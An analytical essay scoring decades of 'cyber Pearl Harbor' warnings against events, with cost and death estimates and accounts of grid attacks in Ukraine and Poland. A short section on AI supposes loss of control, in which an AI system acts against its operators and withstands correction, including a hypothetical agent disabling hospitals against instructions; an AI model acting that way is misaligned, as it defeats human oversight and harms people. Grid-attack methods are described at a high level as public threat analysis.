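# Cyber Pearl Harbor warnings and what their record implies for claims of AI catastrophe

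## What a cyber Pearl Harbor was supposed to be

A cyber Pearl Harbor is a surprise cyberattack on infrastructure that causes physical destruction and loss of life on a national scale. The name refers to Japan's attack on the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941, which brought the United States into the Second World War. American officials, contractors and security experts have warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor since 1991. None has happened, though other cyberattacks have caused blackouts and cost companies billions of dollars. We can now check thirty-five years of warnings against events. We can also compare them with today's warnings of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), if the comparison is fair.

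The supposed target is critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as power, water, hospitals, banking and transport. Much of it depends on industrial control systems, computers that operate physical equipment such as breakers, valves and turbines. An intruder who can send commands to these computers may be able to damage that equipment from another continent. The possibility of physical damage distinguishes the warning from ordinary worries about stolen data.

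### How the phrase spread

Winn Schwartau, a writer on information security, spoke of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" before Congress in 1991, the year he also published *Terminal Compromise*, a novel about a cyberterrorist attack on the United States. *Media, Fear and the Hyperreal* (Conway, 2008) credits him with the first use of the phrase. *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Straub, 2021) mentions others with some claim to it, including the retired Air Force general Robert Marsh and the Pentagon official John Hamre. By 1995 contractors were using it. Ronald Gove of Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) said that an attacker needed only "a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience", according to Elon University's database of predictions.

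At a Senate hearing on 25 June 1996, Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia, asked John Deutch, the director of the CIA, whether the country would need "an electronic Pearl Harbor, so to speak," before it made the problem a priority. Deutch answered that he did not know whether one would come, but that he was prepared to predict "some very, very large and uncomfortable incidents". *The New York Times* printed the exchange the next day, and Young (1996) copied the article to a mailing list under the title *CIA Fears UmpTeen InfoNukes*. Deutch had predicted something milder than the catastrophe Nunn asked about, but Nextgov's *Deutch favors center to avoid 'electronic Pearl Harbor'* (1996) reported his view as being that large-scale attacks on American infrastructure were "all but unavoidable".

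In the same article, Ed Hart, formerly of the National Security Agency (NSA) and by then at SAIC, recalled that an earlier intelligence estimate had reached "bland" conclusions because its drafters could find no "smoking guns". He was not surprised, since good hackers work hard to stay hidden. That may well be true, but the drafters would also have found no smoking guns if there were no such hackers.

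In July 1996 President Clinton set up the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, chaired by Marsh. It had ten members from the federal government and ten from outside, according to a Department of Commerce notice (1997). In its report, *Critical Foundations* (1997), the commission found "no evidence of an impending cyber attack" that could cripple the country's infrastructure. It did find widespread vulnerabilities, and a capability to do harm that was growing "at an alarming rate". (In computer security a vulnerability is a flaw in software, an exploit uses that flaw to break in, and a patch is the update that removes it.) The commission thought the right command to a power station's control computer could be as devastating as a backpack full of explosives.

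Officials kept using the stronger language. Kenneth Minihan, the director of the NSA, told senators in June 1998 that the spread of technology opened "a window of opportunity for an electronic Pearl Harbor", according to Government Executive's *Experts warn of danger of cyber attacks* (1998). He and the CIA's director conceded at the same hearing that random hackers were the more immediate problem. Richard Clarke, the White House adviser on cyberspace security, told ABC News in September 2002 that cyberattacks were "a weapon of mass disruption", cheaper and easier than a weapon of mass destruction. Clarke also spoke of "daily digital Pearl Harbors", which extends the comparison to routine intrusions.

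Conway found 105 mentions of the phrase and its variants in major world newspapers between 1994 and 2004, which she calls a startling frequency. But that is about ten a year, and people probably took the phrase seriously more because of the rank of those who used it than because it appeared often in print.

### Panetta's speech of October 2012

Leon Panetta gave the fullest official version. *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?* (2016) quotes him telling senators that the next Pearl Harbor "could very well be a cyberattack". He was then director of the CIA and was speaking at the hearing on his nomination as secretary of defense. On 11 October 2012, as secretary, he spoke to business executives aboard the USS *Intrepid*, a museum ship in New York.

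Panetta (2012), in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, began with Shamoon, malicious software that two months earlier had overwritten the data on more than 30,000 computers at Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Shamoon contained a wiper, software that destroys data or makes machines unusable. Panetta added that foreign intruders were probing the control systems of American chemical, electricity and water plants and of the transport network, and that some had got in. Security specialists call it prepositioning when an intruder gains hidden access to a system in order to disrupt it later. Panetta did not say whether these intruders meant to disrupt anything, and spying can look much the same as prepositioning from outside until the intruder acts.

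He then said that an aggressor nation or extremist group could derail passenger trains, or trains "loaded with lethal chemicals". It could also contaminate the water supply of major cities or shut down the power grid "across large parts of the country". In the worst case, attackers would strike several kinds of infrastructure at once and disable military systems and communications, alongside a physical attack. Together, he said, such attacks could amount to a cyber Pearl Harbor that would bring "physical destruction and the loss of life" and "paralyze and shock the nation".

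Nearly every verb in that passage is "could". Panetta gave no date or probability, but he called the present "a pre-9/11 moment" and said that attackers were plotting, which suggests he thought the danger was close. Pentagon officials billed the address as the first policy speech on cyberwarfare by a secretary of defense. *Panetta Issues Stiff 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Warning* identified the speech's real target as Congress, where a cybersecurity bill had stalled.

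The reception was mixed. *Pentagon Chief Reveals 'Classified' Cyber Threats … That You Read in August*, a commentary on the Brookings Institution's site, complained that the supposedly new information had been on technology blogs for two months. James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attacked the comparison. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'*, that he could hardly think of a cyberattack that would "kill a lot of people".

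### Turning the warning into a test

People can defend a warning this broad after almost any outcome unless someone specifies beforehand what would count as fulfilling it. The definition at the start has five parts, and an event has to satisfy all of them.

| Part of the claim | What would satisfy it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Defenders have no usable warning of the time and target | An attack that defenders foresee and prepare for |
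| Physical destruction | Equipment, vehicles or buildings break, burn or explode | Theft or publication of data |
| Deaths | People die because of the attack | Inconvenience, cost or fright |
| National scale | The effects reach much of the country | Damage to one company or one town |
| Hostile attacker | A state or group intends the damage | Operator error, faulty software or a storm |

The middle three rows come from Panetta's words. The comparison to 1941 implies surprise and a hostile attacker, and The CyberWire's *Bye bye, cyber Pearl Harbor* (2021) also interprets the phrase as implying a sneak attack by a prepared and determined adversary.

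Some cases are still hard to judge. Shamoon left thousands of computers useless but broke nothing larger, so whether it "destroyed" them depends partly on how the word is defined. Whether deaths are required is a bigger difficulty. *Unpacking cyberterrorism discourse* quotes a definition that requires widespread destruction but only "possible loss of life", so a long national blackout might qualify even if nobody could trace a death to it. If the attack came together with bombs, as in Panetta's worst case, one would also have to judge how much of the damage the cyberattack added.

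Straub instead separates the attacker's goal, the event itself and its effect on the public, so an incident may resemble Pearl Harbor in only one respect, such as alerting people to a threat. This is reasonable for learning from 1941 but a poor way to score a forecast, because it gives the forecaster three chances to be right. People have applied the phrase very freely. The director of the NSA, for example, used it for North Korea's attack on the film company Sony, which was meant to stop the release of a film. A Cato Institute commentary on large thefts of government data points out that nobody could overlook a real cyber Pearl Harbor, which suggests that one probably has not happened if experts have to argue about it.

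### What stood behind the warnings

Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, traced the phrase through American public debate from 1991 to the eve of Russia's operations against the 2016 presidential election. They used rhetorical analysis to study how speakers persuaded with the comparison, and content analysis to sort texts by what they contained. They found that the phrase's meaning stayed largely the same for twenty-five years. It referred to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that would have catastrophic physical effects. Government officials did the most to drive the fear, and news media repeated their claims uncritically. The speakers were often vague about who would carry out such an attack and often gave no evidence.

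Panetta's speech fits this description rather well. He named Russia, China and Iran as countries with cyber capabilities or ambitions, but he described the attacker in his scenario only as a nation or a group, and he gave no place, date or culprit for the break-ins he mentioned.

Other scholars would amend parts of the finding. Straub points out that definitions vary more than "largely stable" suggests. In one, a weaker country uses a cyberattack alongside conventional forces to present the United States with a fait accompli. Both observations can be true because the core idea of a crippling blow to infrastructure persisted, while deaths and explosions appeared in some versions and not others. Conway gives journalists a larger share of the blame. In her account, they helped build the idea of the threat and moved from teenage hackers to hostile states to al-Qaida without ever settling on who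 the enemy was.

An official with secret evidence and an official with none may give the same speech, so the finding is a reason to put less trust in the public warnings but leaves open how large the danger was. Lawson and Middleton go further in *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (C4ISRNET, 2019), their summary for military readers. They argue that worry about doomsday clouded the country's view of the threats it really faced, such as the Russian operations of 2016. The idea of a cyber Pearl Harbor still had defenders. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (Perkovich and Levite, 2017) included a chapter called "Why a Digital Pearl Harbor Makes Sense . . . and Is Possible".

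George Smith had complained about the evidence two decades earlier. In the fall of 1998, in Issues in Science and Technology's *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, he wrote that "the menacing scenarios have remained just that". His strongest example was the claim, repeated hundreds of times in newspapers and reports, that hackers broke into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. Nunn cited much the same figure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace* (1998). The agency responsible had received about 500 reports. It assumed that victims reported only 0.2 percent of intrusions, so it multiplied by 500. If it had guessed 2 percent, its estimate would have been 25,000.

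Smith also looked at who was giving the warnings. A 1997 Defense Science Board report called for $580 million of research spending on computer security, and one of its primary authors was an executive at SAIC, which sold computer security and had also employed Gove. A financial interest is a reason to ask for proof, though it does not make a warning false, and the Pentagon would not give any proof. *Cyberspace and U.S. National Security* (Richelson 2013) describes a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which a team of about 35 people carried out simulated and apparently successful attacks on power and communications networks in several American cities. Hamre said the team had not been allowed to take down the power system, "but we made them prove that they knew how to do it"; that proof stayed secret.

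Smith's own predictions were weaker. He thought computer viruses were nearly useless as weapons, and his response to the idea of an army using them anyway was "So what?" Shamoon shows that he was too confident. He also made his remark about scenarios only seven years after Schwartau's testimony, too soon for the lack of an attack to prove much. How much it proves now depends partly on the base rate, meaning how often a kind of event has happened in a comparable period or set of cases. It also depends on near misses, events that did little harm but show how great harm could happen.

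### Two claims about AI

Warnings of AI catastrophe contain two claims that people often treat as one. The first is about misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with the help of AI. Catastrophic misuse would be an attack that kills on a large scale. The second is about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Both claims involve AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps and act on other systems by themselves.

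Warnings of AI misuse have all five parts of the old warning, including the hostile attacker. Someone must still want the damage, choose a target and accept the risk of retaliation. Whatever has held back cyberattackers since 1991 may also hold back attackers with AI, unless they lacked something that AI supplies. Smith believed that they mainly lacked knowledge, and that saboteurs without inside information about a system would be joyriding through it. If he was right, an AI that can work out how an unfamiliar system operates removes much of that protection.

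Loss of control does not require a hostile attacker. A government can deter another government, but a threat of retaliation would not obviously deter a system that nobody is directing. Thirty-five years of restraint by states therefore provide very little evidence about this claim. The claim also requires something the cyber warnings never did: a system that departs from what its operators want and then withstands their attempts to correct it. The closest precedent in the older record is the worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a person directing each step. Whoever releases a worm may be unable to call it back, but the worm does not work out new ways to keep running when someone tries to remove it.

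Some cases will involve both misuse and loss of control. A criminal might use an AI agent to extort money from one hospital, and the agent might then disable twenty others against the criminal's instructions. The harm to the first hospital is misuse, and the harm to the others is loss of control if the criminal tries to stop the agent and cannot.

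## How the dated predictions turned out

Most of the warnings from 1991 to 2012 cannot turn out false. We can score a prediction only if it names an event, a deadline and a probability. If the event is undefined, the forecaster can choose one afterwards, and if there is no deadline, the forecaster can always say the attack is still to come. Panetta relied on the word "could", which is consistent with a chance of one in two or one in a million.

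Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. If an attack never comes, an official who gave it a 5 percent chance scores 0.0025, and one who gave it 90 percent scores 0.81. A single result doesn't prove much about either official, since an event with a 90 percent chance fails to happen one time in ten. Judging forecasters this way takes many forecasts, and the cyber debate produced hardly any.

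None of the predictions below came with a numerical probability. They do have enough of the other parts for a rough verdict.

### Clapper's "remote" chance

Five months after Panetta spoke aboard the *Intrepid*, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, gave Congress a much calmer estimate. He testified on 12 March 2013 that there was "a remote chance of a major cyberattack against U.S. critical infrastructure systems" in the next two years, according to *Clapper Places Cyber at Top of Transnational Threat List*. He meant an attack that would cause long, widespread disruption of services, such as a regional power outage. GBH's *Is All the Talk About Cyberwarfare Just Hype* (2013) quotes his reasons. He expected most attackers to lack the skill during those two years. He thought Russia and China, which had the skill, were unlikely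 to use it outside a military conflict or a crisis that threatened their vital interests.

This is the closest the record comes to a proper forecast, since it specifies an event and a deadline and expresses the probability in words. It was right. Two weeks before the deadline, Clapper (2015), in *Opening Statement to Worldwide Threat Assessment Hearing*, called North Korea's attack on Sony the most serious and costly cyberattack on American interests up to then. That attack hurt a film company but did not cut off power. If "remote" meant 5 percent, Clapper's Brier score is 0.0025.

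He doesn't deserve too much credit for this, because anyone who calls every disaster unlikely will look good in most years, and his score would have been terrible if the attack had come. He and Panetta served in the same administration and presumably saw much of the same secret evidence, yet Panetta spoke of a "pre-9/11 moment" while he spoke of a remote chance. Secret evidence therefore probably doesn't explain the darker tone of Panetta's speech.

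Two years later, in his better-known statement, *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, Clapper (2015) told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 26 February that the chance of a catastrophic attack by "any particular actor" was "remote" for the time being. He expected many different attackers to carry out a continuing run of "low-to-moderate level cyber attacks", whose harm to the economy and national security would add up, rather than a "Cyber Armageddon" that would debilitate all American infrastructure. He repeated the passage in *Worldwide Cyber Threats* (Clapper, 2015), his statement to the House Intelligence Committee on 10 September.

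This is a weaker forecast than the 2013 version because it has no deadline. It also refers only to "any particular actor", and the chance that at least one actor attacks could be higher. If five states each had an independent 5 percent chance of launching a catastrophic attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Clapper's spoken remarks that February were also more guarded. He told senators that the country had to be prepared for a catastrophic strike. His written statement warned that foreign actors were gaining access to infrastructure that they might quickly disrupt if their intentions became hostile.

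Events have nonetheless gone roughly as he described. The main exception is NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in 2017. It spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, too much to count as low-to-moderate. His prediction that smaller attacks would continue was fairly safe, since they were already happening. The forecast was useful because he also rejected the large attack when other officials were still warning of one.

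### What 61 percent of Pew's respondents expected

The clearest test of the pessimists' predictions was a survey by the Pew Research Center and Elon University, published as *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014). They asked whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would have caused "widespread harm" to a nation's security and its ability to protect itself and its population. Pew defined widespread harm as "significant loss of life", or property losses, damage or theft in the tens of billions of dollars. Of the 1,642 people who answered, 61 percent said yes and 39 percent said no.

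The 61 percent is a share of votes and does not measure how likely anyone thought the attack was. A respondent who put the chance at 55 percent and one who was certain would both have voted yes. The respondents also selected themselves. Pew Research Center (2014) invited more than 12,000 experts and interested members of the public between November 2013 and January 2014, and fewer than one in seven answered this question. They included prominent internet engineers and people from the mailing list of Pew's internet project. Pew warned that the results described only those who replied.

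Some who voted yes do not seem to have used Pew's definition. One common argument was that major attacks had already happened. The usual example was Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant but did not kill large numbers of people or cost tens of billions. Dave Kissoondoyal, who ran KMP Global, voted yes but wrote that he "would not say" a major attack would have caused widespread harm, only that the risks would be there.

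By the end of 2025, nothing had happened that qualifies on the plain reading. No single cyberattack had caused significant loss of life in any country or cost one country tens of billions of dollars. The 2022 attack on the Viasat satellite network probably comes closest to the words about a nation's capacity to defend itself. It was meant to cut off the Ukrainian military's communications, but Ukraine went on fighting.

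Someone who answered "yes" could still argue that NotPetya's financial damage met Pew's threshold of tens of billions of dollars. The White House estimated the worldwide cost at about $10 billion, and one published range runs as high as $57 billion. But Pew asked about harm to *a* nation, and Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* puts the damage in Ukraine, the intended target, at $560 million, or about half a percent of national output. NotPetya meets the threshold only if one pools the losses of 65 countries and then either rounds $10 billion up or takes the highest estimate available.

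The money clause has an odder problem, which is that a forecaster could have been right about the losses without anything else that made the warning frightening coming true. If the usual estimates are right, two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, each cost more than $35 billion. In that case, losses on the scale Pew asked about had already occurred twice by the time it put the question a decade later, and hardly anyone remembers either worm as a national disaster.

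So the 39 percent were right. Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist at SRI International, made one of the better predictions in the canvass. He expected damage in the billions to manufacturing or utilities, building up so slowly that people would accept it as another cost of doing business. His prediction is much closer to the series of smaller attacks Clapper described than to Pearl Harbor.

### From "moderately likely" to "imminent"

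In January 2023 the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, published a far more confident-sounding prediction. *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2023* (World Economic Forum, 2023) describes a survey, with 117 responses, on how likely geopolitical instability was to lead to "a far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event in the next two years". The published chart has three answers: "not very likely", "moderately likely" and "very likely". The top two together account for 93 percent of cyber leaders, who are responsible for security in their organizations, and 86 percent of business leaders, but fewer than half of either group chose "very likely".

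"Moderately likely" is hard to turn into a number. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at 25 percent might well have picked it because "not very likely" sounded too dismissive, even though they didn't think a catastrophe was more likely than not.

The Forum's press office removed the distinction in World Economic Forum's *Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of ‘Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years’* (2023), which says the same 93 and 86 percent believe such an event "is likely in the next two years". The title also changes "event" to "cyberattack", which matters because software can fail on a large scale without an attacker. The release cites surveys, workshops and interviews with over 300 experts and executives, and a reader could easily mistake that for the number who answered the question. A third version, on the World Economic Forum (2023) website and in the report's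 own summary, is that 91 percent of all respondents called the event "at least somewhat likely". Infosecurity Magazine's *#WEF23* (2023) reported the answers accurately, but its headline called a cyber "catastrophe" imminent.

Another figure from the survey suggests that respondents were using "catastrophic" somewhat loosely. Only 43 percent of leaders thought a cyberattack was likely to materially affect their own organization in the same two years, while twice as many expected a far-reaching catastrophe. Both beliefs could be right, since a disaster can miss most companies, but the gap is strangely large. Some of it probably comes from counting "moderately likely" in one figure and not in the other.

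The two years ended in January 2025. Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent who also works in reinsurance, lists four main candidates in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*. Three were attacks involving the file-transfer program MOVEit, the medical payments company Change Healthcare, and CDK, whose software runs car dealerships. The fourth, the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, was a system error with no attacker.

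I would score the Forum's prediction as wrong in the ordinary sense of "catastrophic", the one that made headlines, because most people would not call any of the four events catastrophic. In any other sense, I would call the prediction too vague to score. Insurers would call all four catastrophes in a technical sense, because each caused large losses to many victims at once, and by that standard the predicted event happened four times. But the Forum asked about events that geopolitical instability would cause. One of the four was a bad software update, and criminals carried out the other three for money.

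The table sets these predictions beside two of the older warnings.

| Prediction | Event | Deadline | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutch, 1996 | Very large and uncomfortable incidents | None | None | Too vague to score |
| Panetta, 2012 | An attack that brings destruction and deaths and paralyzes the nation | None | None | Has not happened, but cannot fail |
| Clapper, 2013 | Long, wide-scale disruption of American infrastructure | March 2015 | "Remote" | Right: no such attack |
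| Pew Research Center, 2014 | One attack that kills many people or costs a nation tens of billions | 2025 | 61 percent voted yes | Majority wrong on the plain reading |
| Clapper, 2015 | Many smaller attacks and no "Cyber Armageddon" | None | "Remote" for any one attacker | Right so far, though NotPetya was more than moderate |
| World Economic Forum, 2023 | A catastrophic cyber event that geopolitical instability causes | January 2025 | "Moderately" or "very" likely | Wrong in the ordinary sense of "catastrophic" |

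### What the attacks cost

Johansmeyer has also made the most complete public attempt to add up the damage. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events from 1998 to 2024 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars and hit a significant number of victims. He chose $800 million because a $1 billion threshold would have excluded two of these events, and smaller events leave too little public data.

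The rule about many victims excludes some very expensive attacks, such as the theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax. It also excludes the steady attacks on single companies that Clapper expected to impose cumulative costs. The list therefore covers the kind of event that people feared, a single attack that harms many victims, and can't be used to estimate the total cost of cybercrime.

Several totals from this work are in circulation, and they cover different things.

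| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $310.4 billion | 21 events since 1998, in 2023 dollars |
| $326.4 billion | The earlier events plus the four of 2023 and 2024, in 2024 dollars |
| About $356 billion | The sum of the 24 events in the 2026 paper, which gives its figures in 2025 dollars |
| About $40 billion | State actors only, over 26 years |

The first total comes from *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024). Adding four events to its 21 would give 25, so the 2026 list of 24 is not simply the old list with additions. The 2026 paper's summary by category also adds up to about $378 billion, some $22 billion more than its list of events. Neither discrepancy changes the general picture, but the totals are too imprecise to quote to the nearest billion.

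Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* gives the figure for state actors in its headline but doesn't list the events behind it. Three events in the 2026 paper add up to almost exactly that amount: Yaha at $21.7 billion, NotPetya at $13 billion and the 2017 worm WannaCry at $5.2 billion. If those are the three, more than half of the total depends on one estimate for Yaha, malware from 2003 that came out of the conflict between India and Pakistan. Yaha may not belong in the state total, because hackers who take a country's side don't necessarily work for its government. Without it, the total falls to about $18 billion.

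The early estimates are the weakest part of the data. SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, three worms from 2001 to 2004, account for about $185 billion, just over half of the total. For all three, Johansmeyer uses figures from mi2g, a security firm that did not publish a method and that other experts accused of spreading fear. He treats that criticism as a sign of the firm's credibility, which is hard to accept. Six of the eight estimates for MyDoom are close to $38 billion, but several come from popular lists of the worst viruses and may have copied the same number. The other two range from $4 billion to $22 billion.

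Johansmeyer's damage estimates depend heavily on judgment. For the Melissa virus of 1999, he discards the FBI's figure of $80 million as an outlier and uses $1.3 billion, about sixteen times as much. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, he settles on $1 billion and describes the procedure as close to guesswork. He is open about this and invites others to improve the list.

If the early figures are too high, the true total is lower and the warnings look worse. His claim that losses have fallen steeply since 2004 would also look weaker, because 82 percent of the listed losses come from 1998 through 2004. The later events are safer to rely on. The seven since 2009 total about $24 billion, more than half of it from NotPetya.

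Natural disasters cost far more than cyber events. Johansmeyer cites figures from the reinsurer Swiss Re that put disaster losses at about $4.3 trillion between 1998 and 2021. That is roughly $180 billion a year, compared with about $12 billion a year for the cyber events in his earlier list. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective*, gives disaster losses of $280 billion for 2023 and $318 billion for 2024. He estimates there that the four cyber events of those two years cost $8 billion to $10 billion in total, but the 2026 paper gives only about $5 billion. Even using the higher estimate, a single bad year of natural disasters costs nearly as much as 27 years of cyber catastrophes.

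Johansmeyer's comparison is somewhat unfair to the cyber side because he leaves out every attack below $800 million, while American insurers start calling an event a catastrophe at $25 million of insured losses. Correcting for that would narrow the gap but probably not close it. The word "always" in his 2024 title is a bigger problem. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has published a scenario in which an attack on the financial system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer finds this implausible because it is more than ten times the total losses on his list. He may be right, but past losses don't limit future ones, and a scenario without a probability can't be scored for accuracy any more than Panetta's speech can.

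### How many people have died

The comparison with Pearl Harbor was mainly about casualties and destruction, not money. James Lewis, who attacked the comparison in 2012, reserves the term "cyber catastrophe" for events that cause casualties and destruction on a mass scale, and he counts none in 25 years. Johansmeyer thinks this definition is too strict but does not dispute Lewis's count.

Some people have probably died because of cyberattacks, however, and the best evidence comes from hospitals. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. When it hits a hospital, staff may lose access to records, scans and test results, and ambulances may have to go elsewhere. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied patients at such hospitals in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), using records from Medicare, the American insurance program that mainly covers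 people over 65. Among patients already in the hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from roughly three in a hundred to four in a hundred. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients.

That figure is a statistical excess, so it does not show which patients would otherwise have lived. It also leaves out younger patients and anyone who died after an ambulance took them to a hospital farther away. The full American death toll for those years could easily be higher.

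Individual deaths are much harder to attribute to an attack. In 2020 a woman in Germany died after an ambulance had to bypass a Düsseldorf hospital that ransomware had disabled. Prosecutors investigated the case as a possible homicide but dropped it because they could not show that the delay had killed her. In 2024 criminals attacked the company that ran a London hospital trust's laboratory. The trust concluded in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death.

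These deaths matter for the scoring because they show that cyberattacks do more than cost money. But they are very different from what Panetta described or Pew asked about. The 42 to 67 deaths came from many separate attacks over six years, and the attackers wanted ransom. Clapper's prediction of a series of smaller attacks whose harm adds up describes them better than Pearl Harbor does.

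## Attacks on power grids in Ukraine and Poland

Blackouts are the only disaster on Panetta's list that hackers have caused. The outages they caused in Ukraine lasted a few hours at most, according to the public record. In December 2025, hackers attacked energy sites across Poland but did not interrupt anyone's supply.

High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity across a country, and distribution networks carry it on to homes and businesses. Substations contain transformers, which change the voltage, and breakers, which are large switches that disconnect a line when they open. An intruder who opens a breaker cuts power but leaves the line and the transformer working, so someone can restore power by closing the breaker. An intruder who wrecks the transformer causes a much longer outage. Most of the disagreement about how dangerous these attacks are concerns the difference between these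 two outcomes.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. It was the first blackout publicly attributed to a cyberattack. The most detailed public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, an information-sharing body for North American electricity companies, and SANS, a security training institute.

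The intruders got in by email more than six months before the blackout. Office staff opened Word and Excel files and allowed small programs inside them to run, which gave the intruders remote access. The intruders then stole passwords and used them to move from the office network to the control network. Investigators found no sign that the intruders had exploited any software flaw. The intruders spent much of the following months learning how the three companies worked. Each company ran its grid with a different control system.

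On the day of the outage, the attackers took over the operators' workstations and opened breakers at at least 27 substations. The true number was probably higher, since one of the three companies alone listed 30. None of the malware that investigators found on the companies' computers could have caused the outage by itself, although early reports blamed it. According to the US government's account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, several people operated the breakers remotely, and the attacks on the three companies began within half an hour of each other. Risk Management Magazine's *Grid* (2017) puts the team at about 20 people.

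The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations, and scheduled a shutdown of backup power for some of the companies' own equipment. Thousands of fake calls tied up one call center, so customers could not report outages.

Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. The substations still had manual controls from Soviet times, and the crews finished within six hours, E&E News reported. The companies took much longer to recover their computers. All three were still running their networks under constraints two months later, when the American investigators published their findings.

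E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) at George Mason University reached a similar conclusion by comparing the 225,000 customers affected with a population of more than 40 million. That comparison slightly understates how many people lost power, because a customer is often a whole household. If each customer represented two or three people, the blackout affected between 1 and 2 percent of the population.

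The attack met two parts of the five-part definition of a cyber Pearl Harbor, since it was a surprise and came from a hostile attacker. Researchers blamed Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, and the American government later blamed Russia, in 2021. The attack also caused some physical destruction, if one counts communications devices that nobody could repair. But investigators reported no deaths, and the effects were far from national in scale.

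### Kyiv, December 2016

The next attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a single transmission substation near Kyiv. According to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, it cut off about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the city's consumption, for an hour. More is public about the software the intruders used, which researchers call Industroyer or Crashoverride, than about how they first got in.

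In the 2016 attack, software sent the commands to open the breakers, which people had done themselves in 2015. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes it as the first malware to disrupt a grid in this semi-automatic way. The industrial security firm Dragos warned in *CRASHOVERRIDE* that the attackers had built the software as a framework they could adapt to grids in other countries. That was an obvious step toward attacks that need fewer people. Yet the outage was shorter than the one in 2015, and *Anatomy of an attack* calls the direct effects "rather unimpressive" given what the software might have done.

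Joe Slowik, an analyst at Dragos, later concluded that the hour-long blackout was only meant to be the beginning. The Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* quotes his view that the attackers wanted "to do more than turn the lights off for a few hours". SecurityWeek reported that they had a tool for disabling protective relays, the devices in a substation that detect dangerous currents and open the breakers before equipment burns out. They also tried to wipe the files that operators needed for recovery. In Slowik's reconstruction, the operators would have hurried to restore the power without knowing that the protection was gone, and the restored current could then have damaged the station.

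The attack on the relays failed, so nobody knows how much damage it would have done. Dragos, which sells protection against such attacks, inferred the intention from the attackers' tools and the order in which they used them, and called it the most likely explanation. Still, it is hard to see why anyone who wanted a short blackout would disable the relays. Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 that hackers can in principle destroy power equipment, when it wrecked a diesel generator with a simulated cyberattack.

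Ukraine limited the harm from the 2015 attack by restoring power quickly. If Slowik is right, the attackers learned from this and tried a year later to make quick restoration itself cause damage.

### Ukraine in 2022

In April 2022, about six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began, attackers tried and failed to cause a blackout that could have affected 2 million people. It would have been by far the largest blackout hackers had ever caused. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) describes the attempt as following the pattern of the 2015 and 2016 attacks, with additional software meant to obstruct the recovery. Early reports that the attack had hit nine substations were wrong.

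Other Russian cyberattacks during the war briefly interrupted supply in some places, but missiles caused far more disruption. Strikes in November 2022 left 4.5 million people without power, and the bombing shut down 40 percent of Ukraine's grid. Most of these strikes hit the transmission network, including large transformers that take a long time to replace.

The comparison is very direct because the same government attacked the same grid in the same year with both kinds of weapon. By then, it also had at least seven years of experience hacking Ukrainian power companies.

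### Poland, 29 December 2025

The Polish attacks came on December 29, during snowstorms and low temperatures. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that produces electricity and supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes the attacks as "purely destructive" and compares them to arson.

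At the farms, the attackers entered through security devices that were exposed to the internet and required only a password. Much of the equipment behind those devices still had its default passwords. The attackers damaged controllers at the substations that connect the farms to the grid, and the distribution companies lost contact with the sites. The turbines and solar panels kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thought the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well, but concluded that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilized the Polish grid at that time.

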